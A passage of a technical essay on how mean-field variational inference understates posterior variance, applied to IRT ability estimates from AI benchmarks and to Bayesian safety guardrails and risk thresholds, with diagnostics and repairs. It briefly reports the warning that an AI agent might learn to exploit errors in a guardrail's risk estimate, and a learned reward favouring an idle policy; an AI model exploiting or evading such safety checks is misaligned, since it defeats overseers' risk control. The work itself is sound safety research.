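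Rankings and predictions about items in the table therefore remain reliable. The chance of a right answer depends on θ − d, whose variance is overestimated by about 1%. Nominal 95% intervals for the difficulties hold 94% or 95% of the posterior mass. The error affects statements about one model's absolute ability, such as whether it exceeds a fixed threshold.

The accuracy of the mean-field variance also depends on what "absolute" ability means. *The Masked Advantage* fixes the scale by forcing the difficulties to average zero. In the balanced example, the effects of the difficulties on each ability then sum to zero, so the abilities no longer depend on the difficulties and the mean-field variance is exact. But ability is now measured relative to the average item in this test. If the evaluator later swaps in harder items, the same number describes a stronger model.

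### When gaps between models go wrong too

The cancellation requires that the models answer the same items. Suppose the ten models form two groups of five, and each group answers its own set of 100 items. If the second group scores higher, its models may be better or its items easier, and only the prior can distinguish between these explanations. With a difficulty prior precision of 0.1, the exact variance of the difference between two models from different groups is 2.6 times the mean-field value, and a nominal 95% mean-field interval contains about 77% of the exact posterior mass. Tables that combine several benchmarks, with different models tested on each, fall between this extreme and the balanced case. *The Masked Advantage* handles this problem well. It compares two separate pools of questions, culture-specific and general, but first subtracts abilities measured on the same pool in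 two languages, which cancels errors in the pool's overall difficulty.

Even when models answer the same items, errors in item difficulty cancel only approximately when their abilities are compared. A strong model's estimated ability depends mostly on the hard items and a weak model's on the easy ones, so an error in the difficulty difference between hard and easy items affects the estimated gap between the models. This should matter least for models of similar ability, which are hard to rank.

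Discriminations add another quantity that the answers can't determine, the unit of the scale. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, so only the prior fixes the unit. A fit that treats abilities and discriminations as independent will understate the uncertainty about the unit, and therefore about the size of the gap between two models. The order of the two models is more reliable, because stretching the scale doesn't reverse it.

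*Variational Item Response Theory* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2020) keeps some of the dependence by letting the approximate posterior of each person's ability depend on the item parameters. In the ten-model example, with the difficulties still independent of one another, this would raise the posterior mass in the interval only from 81% to 83% under the vaguer prior, and from 92% to 93% under the tighter one. The gain is small because an error in the overall level moves all the difficulties together, and independent difficulties can't represent that. This limitation hardly matters for Wu and colleagues' aims, which were speed and better predictions of missing answers.

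### Evidence from tests taken by people

Psychometricians have measured the accuracy of variational standard errors on simulated exams, where the true abilities are known. Natesan, Nandakumar and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes*, simulated 250 to 2,000 students taking tests of 10, 20 or 40 items, with 100 data sets for each combination. They fitted the Rasch and two-parameter models under several priors, using both a factorised approximation and MCMC. The cleanest comparison uses the "matched" prior, the distribution that generated the data. For the Rasch model, the average results were as follows.

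| Rasch model, matched prior | Actual error | Variational standard error | MCMC standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student ability | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Item difficulty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These figures show no serious problem with mean-field inference, at least for exams of this shape, which is what the formula above predicts. With 1,000 students and 20 items, it puts the mean-field standard deviation of an ability only about 0.2% too low. Swapping the roles of students and items in the formula shows that the standard deviation of a difficulty should be about 10% too low. The measured mean-field standard errors for difficulty were 0.01 below the MCMC ones at every sample size, for instance 0.10 against 0.11 with 500 students, but two decimal places are too few for a precise check.

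In a table of AI models the proportions are reversed, with few test takers and many items. The larger error is therefore in the abilities, which are usually what evaluators want to know.

The two-parameter results are less reassuring. Under the matched prior, the variational standard error of a discrimination averaged 0.08, while the actual error and the MCMC standard error were both 0.12. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true discrimination about 81% of the time. Adding students did not reduce the understatement, as the ratio of variational to MCMC standard errors was 0.71 with 250 students and 0.63 with 2,000. This is consistent with large-sample theory, in which the understatement persists as data accumulate. The variational standard error was 0.10 for difficulties, against an actual error of 0.13, and was again nearly right for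 abilities.

Natesan and colleagues report that the variational standard errors were among the lowest in all but one case, and they count this in the method's favour. But a low standard error is a merit only if the actual error is equally low, and the errors in the discrimination estimates were larger than their standard errors indicated.

The exception was the ability standard error in the two-parameter model under a hierarchical prior, in which the centres and spreads of the priors are unknown. It was 0.80, while the actual error was 0.47. The gap may reflect a difference in units rather than severe underconfidence. Compared with the matched prior, the hierarchical prior gave standard errors about 1.7 times larger for abilities and difficulties, and smaller by a similar factor for discriminations, as would happen if the ability scale were stretched by 1.7. Natesan and colleagues describe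 realigning the estimates to the true scale before calculating the actual errors, but mention no such step for the standard errors. The 0.80 is therefore poor evidence that mean-field inference can overstate the variance of an ability.

Hierarchical priors also produced the largest disagreement between the methods. In the Rasch model, the average standard error of the difficulties was 0.35 under MCMC and 0.09 under the variational fit. Such a prior barely constrains the overall level of the scale, so the exact posterior for each difficulty should be wide, and a mean-field fit should miss most of that width. The direction of the gap therefore agrees with theory, but its size is not reliable, because the researchers kept only 1,000 MCMC draws and suspected that this was sometimes too few.

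Correlations between several abilities are even harder to estimate. Stan, a widely used statistics program, has a general-purpose variational algorithm that fits independent Gaussians by default. In simulated exams covering two or four abilities with a true correlation of 0.75, it underestimated that correlation by 10% to 28%, and a larger sample did not clearly help. Stan issued warnings about its approximation for every simulated data set. On the answers of 35,922 Spanish students to the 2018 PISA tests, the algorithm estimated the correlation between science and mathematics at 0.42, while MCMC gave 0.81. The variational fit took 16 minutes and MCMC took 21 hours. The estimate itself is wrong here, as well as its margin of error. An evaluator who used such a fit to check whether AI models good at coding also tend to be good at biology could badly underestimate the connection.

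### Standard errors added afterwards

Some variational methods in psychometrics estimate item parameters without producing a posterior for them. Gaussian variational expectation-maximisation (GVEM), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each student a Gaussian distribution over several abilities but gives each item parameter only a best estimate, so the standard errors for the item parameters must be calculated separately.

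Xiao (2024), in *Gaussian Variational Estimation of MIRT and Its Applications in Large-Scale Assessments*, tested two ways of doing this. One starts from the information that the data would contain about an item if every student's abilities were visible, and corrects it for the share of information that is missing because they are not:

variance = (variance if abilities were visible) / (1 − share of information missing)

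For a single parameter, the corrected standard error is the standard error it would have if abilities were observed, divided by the square root of the share of information that is not missing. If an item's difficulty would have a standard error of 0.10 with observed abilities and half the information is missing, the corrected value is 0.14. Without the correction, the standard error would be too small, which is the error Han and Yang derived for latent variables. GVEM alternates between updating abilities and updating items, and the correction estimates the missing share from how slowly these updates converge. Alternatively, a bootstrap simulates 50 new data sets from the fitted model and refits the model to each one.

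*A Note on Standard Errors for Multidimensional Two-Parameter Logistic Models* (Xiao, Wang and Xu, 2024) compares methods for estimating these errors. Xiao and colleagues simulated 1,000 students answering 30 or 45 items that measured three or five abilities, with weak or strong correlations between the abilities. They checked each method's standard errors against the actual variation in its estimates over 50 repetitions. They report that the bootstrap, combined with priors on the item parameters, had the least bias under most conditions. The missing-information method was the fastest, but its standard errors were too large.

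A variational fit can thus have standard errors that are too high, too low or about right, depending on the procedure used to compute them. Both procedures compared here concern items. For AI evaluation, one would want the same test for abilities, with a few dozen test takers instead of 1,000.

### From students to AI models

The algebra of the Rasch model applies unchanged to AI models, but the assumption that test takers are independent draws from some population fits them poorly. Many language models share a base model or training data, so the 35th model may add little information about the items beyond what the other 34 provide. *Joint Estimation* makes the related point that repeated queries can reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't add new test takers. If 35 related models provided only as much information as 10 independent ones, the standard deviation of a difficulty in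 the RIDE calculation would be about 0.53 instead of 0.32. That error would be larger than any the mean-field approximation makes for difficulties in the examples here.

Benchmark items also come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. Suppose 100 items form 20 clusters of five, and within a cluster a model's unexpected successes and failures have a correlation of 0.3. The real variance of its ability estimate is then 2.2 times what it would be with independent items, so a nominal 95% interval would cover the true ability only about 81% of the time. The formula-based standard errors for abilities in *Joint Estimation* have the same problem, because they are calculated as if different items were independent.

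Jo and Wilson also point out that a person's slips on an exam are roughly random, but an AI model's performance can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding prompt. Benchmark designers usually choose a single wording for each question, so the effect of that wording gets mixed up with the question's difficulty and the model's ability. Adding more questions in the same style doesn't necessarily average it out.

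Comparing the variational posterior with a reference posterior would reveal none of these problems. Long MCMC runs on the same Rasch model would rely on the same false assumptions, so a variational interval could hold 95% of the posterior mass and still have poor coverage of the true ability. For AI benchmarks, the mean-field error could easily be the smaller part of the overconfidence, especially in estimated ability gaps between models that answered the same items.

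Comparing a mean-field posterior over AI models' abilities with a long MCMC run on the same answers would still be worthwhile, and it would probably take little computing time. No published study appears to have done this. RIDE's table has 2,035 unknowns and 70,000 answers. The largest exams that Natesan and colleagues simulated had 2,000 students and 40 items, which means at least 2,040 unknowns and 80,000 answers. Under one set of priors, their MCMC software needed 336 seconds for an exam of that size.

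## Risk thresholds and safety bounds computed from an approximate posterior

With ten AI models, 100 items and a vague prior on difficulty, a mean-field fit gives each ability about two thirds of the correct standard deviation. Many evaluators could accept that error, but it causes a much larger relative error in the probability that an ability exceeds a danger threshold well above its estimate.

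### How the error grows in the tail

Suppose the posterior is Gaussian and the threshold lies k true standard deviations above the mean. For an approximation with the same mean but two thirds of the true standard deviation, the threshold lies 1.5k of the approximation's standard deviations above the mean.

| Distance to threshold (true standard deviations) | True probability of exceeding it | Reported probability | True divided by reported |
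|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 6.7% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.00034% | 400 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0000001% | 32,000 |

The tail of a Gaussian falls roughly as exp(−k²/2), so from k = 2 upwards the last column is close to 1.5 × exp(0.625k²). Even when the error in the spread is small, its effect on the tail probability grows roughly exponentially with k². With the tighter difficulty prior, the mean-field standard deviation was only 10% too low, but the probability of exceeding a threshold three standard deviations away would still be too low by a factor of three.

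Developers may instead set a limit on risk and go ahead if the reported probability is below it. If the approximate posterior has two thirds of the correct spread, a reported risk of 1% is really 6%, and a reported risk of one in a million is about one in 1,300. The stricter the limit, the larger the factor by which the true risk exceeds it. If the estimate is already above the threshold, the approximation instead understates the chance that the system is below it.

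A Gaussian approximation can also have the wrong shape. If the true posterior is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, 0.59% of it lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian with exactly the right variance puts 0.13% there. If the Gaussian's standard deviation is only two thirds of the true value, its estimate of the probability above the same threshold is about 1,700 times too low.

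### A low quantile of a policy's value

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses the lower tail of a posterior to look for unsafe policies. Its method, Bayesian REX, starts from 12 ranked demonstrations of an Atari game. The researchers train a network to compress each moment of play into 64 features, then freeze it. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of these features. The likelihood applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total rewards of each pair of demonstrations, and MCMC samples the weights.

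Each sampled weight vector w gives a policy the value w · Φ, where Φ is the vector of feature totals that the policy accumulates in an average game. Bayesian REX computes this value for thousands of samples and reports the 5th percentile. Under the model, the policy's true value exceeds that figure with 95% probability.

In the shooting game Beam Rider, the researchers included a policy that does nothing. It scores no points but survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out, and the learned reward tends to be higher for longer games. The do-nothing policy had a mean value of 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of the four policies that play the game, but its 5th percentile was −1,557, against 31.5 for that same policy. A developer who looked only at the mean would pick the do-nothing policy, even though its 5th percentile marks it as very risky.

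This result would hold unless the value distributions were about 36 times too narrow, at which point the idle policy's 5th percentile would overtake the best player's. The margin is much smaller in Breakout, where the idle policy never releases the ball. Its 5th percentile of 1.0 is below those of three of the four playing policies. If every value distribution were a third narrower, the idle policy would rank first, with a 5th percentile of 14.4 against the best player's 8.8.

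Brown and colleagues also calculated the 5th percentiles using dropout instead of MCMC. In three of the five games, dropout ranked the idle policy above all four playing policies. The dropout networks were also trained without some of the tasks used to learn Bayesian REX's features, so the approximation may not be the only cause of this ranking.

MCMC did not prevent every failure. In Seaquest, Bayesian REX gave the idle policy a 5th percentile of 842.5 and gave the best players about 25. The prior probably contributed, because it requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative total reward, which favours weights that reward every extra step. When the researchers added one low-ranked demonstration of idling, the idle policy's 5th percentile fell to −578. More accurate sampling of the original posterior probably would not have fixed the problem.

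These tests check whether the bounds put policies in the right order, not whether 95% of true values exceed them. Brown and colleagues also say that the bounds depend on good features, accurate rankings and a sampler that explores the posterior quickly.

### An upper bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if an upper bound on the action's probability of causing harm is too high. The guardrail uses a posterior over a countable set of theories about the world, each of which gives a harm probability for every action. Averaging over the posterior can miss a danger that only the true theory predicts, if that theory is still improbable. The researchers therefore look for a plausible theory that predicts a lot of harm.

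If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Given enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The chosen theory's harm probability is therefore at least as high as the true theory's. The proof doesn't specify how much data is enough.

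A second result drops the independence assumption, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This works because the chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

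Both results require the posterior to be exact and the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. The second also depends on theories with very low posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high, with 1,024 equally likely reward rules. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, so the guardrail has to keep theories with posterior probabilities as low as about one in 20,000.

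An overly narrow approximation would drop many of these theories. Suppose the 1,024 theories are values of one parameter, spaced a tenth of a posterior standard deviation apart, and the posterior is Gaussian. With the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps theories up to 3.6 standard deviations from the centre and leaves out 0.03% of the probability. If the approximation has two thirds of the correct standard deviation, the guardrail keeps theories only up to 2.5 true standard deviations from the centre and leaves out about 1% of the true probability. If predicted harm rises with the parameter, the resulting bound is too low.

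The slot machine experiment could not show this effect, because an exact posterior over 1,024 rules is easy to compute. It did show a tradeoff between preventing harm and allowing actions. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but when α was close to one it rejected so few that the machine often exploded. At large values of α, the bound was usually too low for actions whose true harm probability was 50%, even with the exact posterior.

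The researchers' open problems include how to compute the posterior and what effect approximation errors have. They suggest computing it with Monte Carlo methods and amortised inference, in which a trained network estimates the posterior quickly at run time. They don't propose a mean-field approximation, so the mean-field variance formula doesn't give the size of their error. They also warn that the agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

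### The programme in 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety argument from LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. The proposed system uses a Predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

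Bengio and colleagues judge safety relative to the exact posterior, not the truth, and assume that the model class contains a correct causal model. They also assume that with more training the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it receives in use. They leave the size of the approximation error at a given computing budget to future work. They acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training can be overconfident on some questions, and recommend conservative margins and withholding answers when the approximation error is large.

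Such margins are hard to set for rare harms. If the Predictor's probabilities can be off by one percentage point, even an estimate of zero cannot establish that a harm has a probability below 0.1%. A small error in probability can also be a large error in log-odds. At three standard deviations, the true and reported probabilities in the table differ by only 0.13 percentage points, but their log-odds differ by 6.

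The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The researchers expect this chance to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates of risk. They illustrate this with 10,000 safety judgements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be 10^(−20,000).

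The theorem does not assume independence, and an approximation that was too narrow everywhere could produce many of these errors together without any hidden goal. This would not contradict the theorem, because its bound contains a factor for how much training increases the share of dangerous Predictors, and a training method that systematically understated risk could make that factor large. The researchers note that the factor can't be computed directly in practice.

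### Why the model may matter more than the approximation

A critic could still argue that approximation error is the wrong priority. Statistical models are rarely correct, judges and benchmarks are biased, and conditions change after deployment. Any of these problems can make even an exact posterior overconfident.

In an example from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the data are tosses of a fair coin, but the prior allows only two theories, that heads has probability p and that it has probability 1 − p. If p is 0.6, then after 10,000 tosses there is a more than 85% chance that the exact posterior gives one of these false theories a probability above 99.9%. The favoured theory keeps changing as the tosses continue.

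Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove a general result that supports the critic. When no parameter value reproduces the true distribution of the data, both the exact posterior and the mean-field posterior concentrate on the same value, the one whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. The two posteriors therefore make the same predictions in the limit of unlimited data, and the error that remains comes from the wrong model. They conclude that someone who wants good predictions should work on the model before the approximation.

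When the model is wrong, understated variance need not lead to low coverage, because even exact credible intervals can then contain the true value too seldom or too often.

### When the errors add and when they offset

Wang and Blei's result on predictions does not extend to the probability that a parameter exceeds a threshold. If the exact and mean-field posteriors both concentrate on a value below the threshold, both probabilities go to zero as data accumulate, but the mean-field one falls much faster. Suppose both posteriors are normal and the mean-field standard deviation is two-thirds of the exact one. With four times as much data, a threshold that was two exact standard deviations away is four away, and the exact probability goes from 17 times the mean-field one to 32,000 times.

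The mean-field approximation does more harm when the model is wrong in a way that already makes the exact posterior too narrow. Suppose the noise in the data has twice the standard deviation that the model assumes, so the exact posterior has half the spread it should have. For a threshold two correct standard deviations above the estimate, the right probability is 2.3%. The exact posterior under the wrong model gives 0.003%, and a mean-field fit with two thirds of that spread gives one in a billion. Some decisions would be wrong even without the approximation. If the limit on acceptable risk is 1%, for example, the exact posterior under the wrong model puts the risk below the limit when the right probability is above it.

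Overstated noise in the model can offset the understated variance of a mean-field fit. In a regression with a very weak prior and two parameters whose posterior correlation is 0.745, a mean-field fit gives standard deviations two thirds as large as the exact ones. If the model assumes noise with 1.5 times the real standard deviation, the nominal 95% interval for each parameter has 95% coverage. This is a coincidence and does not extend to other quantities, such as the sum of the parameters, which has 86% coverage, or their difference, which has over 99.9%. Correcting the noise estimate lowers coverage for each parameter to 81%.

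Biased data shift the centre of the posterior. Suppose an AI system's real capability is 1.0, above the danger threshold of 0.9, but the benchmark misses some of its skills, so the posterior is centred at 0.7. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives a 2.3% probability that the system is over the threshold. A mean-field fit with two thirds of that standard deviation gives 0.13%. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the mean-field fit is as narrow as an exact posterior would be after 2.25 times as many biased observations. Correcting the approximation error would leave the bias in place, but the evaluator would be less certain that the system is below the threshold.

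An accurate posterior also makes a bad model easier to detect, because when predictions from an approximate posterior fail, the developer can't tell whether the model or the approximation caused the failure.

### Which decisions depend on the tail

Picking the answer with the highest expected reward, or ranking systems by estimated ability, requires only accurate posterior means. Ranking policies by a low quantile also depends on the posterior's spread, as the Breakout example shows.

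An average over the posterior can also depend on its tail. If harm occurs exactly when some parameter exceeds a threshold, the average probability of harm is the posterior probability that the parameter exceeds that threshold.

Noise in individual outcomes can hide the error in the posterior variance. Suppose uncertainty about the parameter makes up a tenth of the variance of the next outcome, and noise makes up the rest. If the approximate posterior has two thirds of the correct standard deviation, the computed probability that the next outcome exceeds a limit three true standard deviations above the mean is too low by a factor of only 1.3. Averaging over many outcomes reduces the noise but not the uncertainty about the parameter. For the average of 1,000 outcomes, with the limit again three true standard deviations above the mean, the computed probability is too low by a factor of about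 350.

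## Detecting and repairing understated variance

A tail probability from a mean-field fit can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, and the fitted means and variances do not show whether it is. Variational software reports the ELBO as its measure of success, but the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the reverse KL. Because log p(x) is unknown, an excellent fit and a very poor one can have the same ELBO. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, point out that there is no ELBO threshold above which a fit becomes trustworthy.

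Knowing the reverse KL would not be enough to detect understated variance. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a standard Gaussian approximates a Student t posterior. As the degrees of freedom fall towards 2, the posterior variance grows without limit, but the reverse KL stays below 0.12. At 2.02 degrees of freedom, the true variance is 101 and the fitted variance is 1. The missing variance comes from rare, distant values. These barely affect the reverse KL because it averages over the fitted Gaussian, which gives them almost no probability.

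### Comparison with a long sampling run

The most direct check is to run MCMC on the same model and data and compare the spreads. If that takes too long, an evaluator can run both methods on a smaller version of the problem, but the mean-field error can change with size. In the Rasch example with ten AI models and a vague difficulty prior, a nominal 95% mean-field interval for an ability holds 92% of the posterior mass with 10 items, 81% with 100 and 72% with 1,000. A check on 10 items would therefore miss most of the error at 1,000. Comparing the methods at two or three sizes would at least show the trend.

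### Importance weights and k-hat

Yao and colleagues' main diagnostic needs no MCMC. The evaluator draws parameter values from q and computes the ratio p(θ, data)/q(θ) for each draw. If q is too narrow, this ratio becomes very large in q's tails, and a few draws dominate. The evaluator then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ratios. The fitted shape parameter, k-hat, estimates k, which measures how heavy the tail of the ratios is. The ratios have finite moments only up to order 1/k. Yao and colleagues treat a k-hat below 0.5 as good, from 0.5 to 0.7 as usable and above 0.7 as a warning.

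For a Gaussian posterior and its mean-field fit, the theoretical value has a simple form. The moment of order α is finite only if αΣ⁻¹ + (1 − α)Ψ⁻¹ is positive definite, and working through the eigenvalues gives

k = 1 − (smallest ratio of fitted to true variance over all weighted sums)

The quantity in brackets is Goplerud and colleagues' uncertainty quantification fraction. For two parameters with equal variance and correlation ρ, k is |ρ|. At the 0.7 threshold, the fit gives each parameter 51% of its true variance, and the parameter's nominal 95% interval contains 84% of the posterior mass. If the correlation is positive, the nominal 95% interval for the sum contains 72%. A fit can therefore pass this test and still be too overconfident for checking an estimate against a safety threshold.

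The test can also fail a fit that is good enough. In the Rasch example with 100 items and the tighter difficulty prior, the ability intervals hold 92% of the posterior mass and the gaps between models have the right variance. But k is 0.83, because the fit badly understates the uncertainty about the overall level of the scale. k reflects the worst-estimated combination of parameters, even if nobody plans to report it.

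Experiments show the same mismatch. Huggins and colleagues fitted two heavy-tailed approximations to the Eight Schools model. The approximation with the lower k-hat (0.40 versus 0.55) had about eight times the error in its standard deviations. In penalised regressions, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found that higher k-hat values were associated with prediction intervals that were too wide, but had no clear link with prediction error. A high k-hat is therefore evidence that q differs from the posterior, but not that predictions are overconfident.

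The k-hat test can fail to detect that an approximation has missed a peak. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its mass in one narrow peak and 20% in another. If a Gaussian is fitted to the first peak, the ratio of the posterior density to the Gaussian density is 0.8 at practically every draw, so k-hat is about 0. They suggest fitting from several widely spread starting points, because the fits may converge to different peaks.

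The same ratios can also be used to repair a fit. Smoothing the largest ratios and then weighting each draw by its ratio turns averages over q into estimates of posterior averages. Huggins and colleagues tried this on a regression with two correlated coefficients. For the usual reverse-KL fit, with a k-hat of 0.92, weighting reduced the error in the standard deviations only from 0.73 to 0.49. For a wider mean-field fit, with a k-hat of 0.34, it reduced the error from 0.09 to below 0.01. They conclude that k-hat is good for predicting whether reweighting will work but unreliable for judging the accuracy of the unweighted fit.

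### Simulated data with known answers

Simulation-based calibration tests the whole procedure on data with known parameter values. The evaluator draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a data set from them, fits the approximation and records how much of its probability lies below the true value of each parameter. Over many repetitions, an exact posterior gives a flat histogram of these probabilities. A U-shaped histogram means the approximation is too narrow, a hump in the middle means it is too wide, and a lopsided histogram suggests its centre is biased. If two parameters always had a posterior correlation of 0.9, 39% of the true values would fall outside the nominal 95% mean-field interval.

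Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions of a linear regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations. The histograms they show were U-shaped, which revealed understated variance, although k-hat was 0.61 on a data set from the same model. Their proposed test checks only for asymmetry, because they expect most variational fits to fail a test for flatness. Someone who cares about the spread should also check whether the histograms are flat.

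The method works for any quantity the evaluator can calculate from the parameters, such as the gap between two abilities or the reward difference between two answers. It requires one fit per repetition. Distinguishing 92% coverage from 95% takes more than 100 repetitions, because the standard error of a measured coverage near 95% is then 2.2 percentage points, but 1,000 repetitions are enough because they reduce it to 0.7 points.

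Because the result is an average over the prior, it may not apply to the observed data. A vague prior on item difficulty produces many items that all models get right or all get wrong. The mean-field error is smaller for such answers, so the simulated fits could look better than the real one. Yao and colleagues found a related problem in a cancer classifier with 7,129 features and 72 patients. One coefficient passed the test because its errors cancelled on average, yet the fit strongly underestimated it on the real data. The simulations also assume the statistical model is correct, so they can't detect biased judges or related test takers.

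### Held-out data

Held-out data test both the model and the approximation, but noise in the outcomes can hide an error in the parameter variance. Suppose parameter uncertainty makes up a tenth of the variance of each outcome, and the fit understates that tenth by half. Coverage of a nominal 95% prediction interval then falls only to 94.4%, and an evaluator would need about 5,000 independent held-out cases to detect the drop.

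Scores for predicted probabilities can improve as the posterior approximation gets worse. When Yao and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with increasingly correlated inputs, the mean-field approximation became less accurate, but its score on held-out data improved because the prediction task became easier. The approximation also scored better than the exact posterior, which they attribute to the approximation's narrowness combined with a misspecified model.

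### Error bounds

Huggins and colleagues wanted a guarantee of accuracy instead of a warning that the approximation may be poor. They use the Wasserstein distance, which has the same units as the parameters. If the 2-Wasserstein distance between q and the posterior is at most ε, each parameter's mean and standard deviation under q are within ε of their values under the posterior.

To bound the distance between the posterior and q, one can estimate an upper bound on log p(x) and subtract the ELBO, which is a lower bound. Twice this gap bounds a divergence between the posterior and q, and the spread of q is used to convert that into a bound on the distance. The calculation needs only draws from q, but the estimate of the upper bound on log p(x) is unreliable when k-hat exceeds 0.7.

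In practice the bounds are loose. A full-covariance fit to the two-coefficient regression had errors of about 0.01 or less in its means and standard deviations, but the bound was 0.39. For a good fit to Eight Schools, the combined error in the standard deviations was 0.03 and the bound was 15. That model's posterior has a standard deviation of at most 9.7 in any direction, so a bound of 15 rules out very little. The bounds correctly ranked the full-covariance fit ahead of the mean-field ones, but they would rarely be tight enough for a safety case that needs a standard deviation to within 10%. Like k-hat, they can also miss a second peak. If no draw from q lands near it, the estimated upper and lower bounds are both too low by the same amount, and the gap between them looks small.

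### Linear response

Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, adapted a repair from statistical physics that uses the accurate part of a mean-field fit, its means, to recover the inaccurate part. Multiply the posterior by an exponential tilt and rescale:

p_α(θ) ∝ p(θ | data) × exp(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …)

The mean of θᵢ under p_α is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating it with respect to αⱼ and setting α to zero gives

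average of θᵢθⱼ − (average of θᵢ)(average of θⱼ) = Cov(θᵢ, θⱼ)

The posterior covariance of two parameters is the rate at which the mean of one changes as the posterior is tilted towards higher values of the other. If the mean-field means are right, and stay right under a slight tilt, their rates of change are the correct covariances.

Take the two-parameter posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and tilt it by a small amount α towards higher θ₁. With both means starting at zero, the coordinate ascent updates are

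m₁ = 0.19α + 0.9m₂

m₂ = 0.9m₁

The first update moves m₁ by 0.19α, which corresponds to the mean-field variance of 0.19. Then m₂ rises by 0.9 times as much, which raises m₁ again, and so on until the updates settle at m₁ = 0.19α/(1 − 0.81) = α and m₂ = 0.9α. Dividing by α gives the exact variance of 1 and covariance of 0.9. The mean-field variance includes only the first update and leaves out the feedback through the other parameter.

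Nobody has to carry out the tilting. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017), by the same three researchers, gives the general formula

corrected covariance = g H⁻¹ gᵀ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reverse KL with respect to the fitted means and spreads, and g holds the derivatives of the quantities of interest. For a Gaussian posterior, the part of H that concerns the means is Σ⁻¹, so inverting it returns Σ for any number of parameters. The correction also restores the variance lost by treating latent variables as independent of the model's parameters, provided H includes both.

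Giordano and colleagues compared the corrected standard deviations with those from MCMC on four models from Stan's library of examples. The corrected values were consistently close to MCMC's, while the uncorrected ones often were not, and the method ran about five times faster than MCMC. The comparison somewhat favoured the correction because they had excluded models where the mean-field means were wildly wrong. In an ecological model whose means were slightly wrong, some of the corrected standard deviations were wrong too.

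They also fitted a logistic regression to 61,895 advertising clicks, with a separate effect for each of 5,000 advertisers. MCMC took 21,066 seconds, while the mean-field fit took 57 seconds, or 553 with corrected covariances for all the effects. The correction was feasible because any two advertisers' effects are linked only through the shared parameters, so most entries of H are zero. Without this sparsity, the speed advantage over MCMC shrinks once a model has thousands of parameters.

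The correction requires a true optimum. Ordinary stochastic gradient fitting did not get close enough to one, so the researchers fixed the random draws in advance and used a second-order optimiser. They note that any difference between the corrected and uncorrected variances is a sign that the approximation is inadequate, so the correction is also a useful diagnostic.

Linear response does not find missed peaks. For the posterior with equal peaks at −5 and 5, a Gaussian fitted to the right-hand peak moves under a tilt as though the other peak did not exist, so the corrected variance is about 1 when the true variance is 26. The method also returns only a covariance, so a Gaussian tail probability calculated from it would still be too low if the posterior has heavy tails.

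### Families that keep some correlations

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can match any Gaussian posterior exactly, but it is harder to fit. In the two-coefficient regression, Huggins and colleagues found that it reduced the error in the standard deviations from 0.73 to below 0.01. On their larger Stan models, however, Giordano and colleagues found that Stan's full-covariance option gave much worse means than its mean-field option, so a fit from a richer family also needs to be checked.

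A diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one takes less computation. If every pair of parameters has the same positive correlation, rank one is enough, because a single shared direction accounts for all the correlation. When the posterior has many strongly correlated directions, a low-rank family must omit most of them, and Harvey and colleagues show in their regressions that predictions can then still have too much variance.

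Block-structured families allow correlations within groups of parameters but not between them, and the obvious grouping can be useless. Suppose an evaluator puts all the abilities of a Rasch model in one block and all the difficulties in another. This leaves out the dependence that matters, which is between abilities and difficulties. In the Gaussian approximation, the abilities are independent of one another given the difficulties, so the best ability block has no correlations and exactly the same variances as under full factorization.

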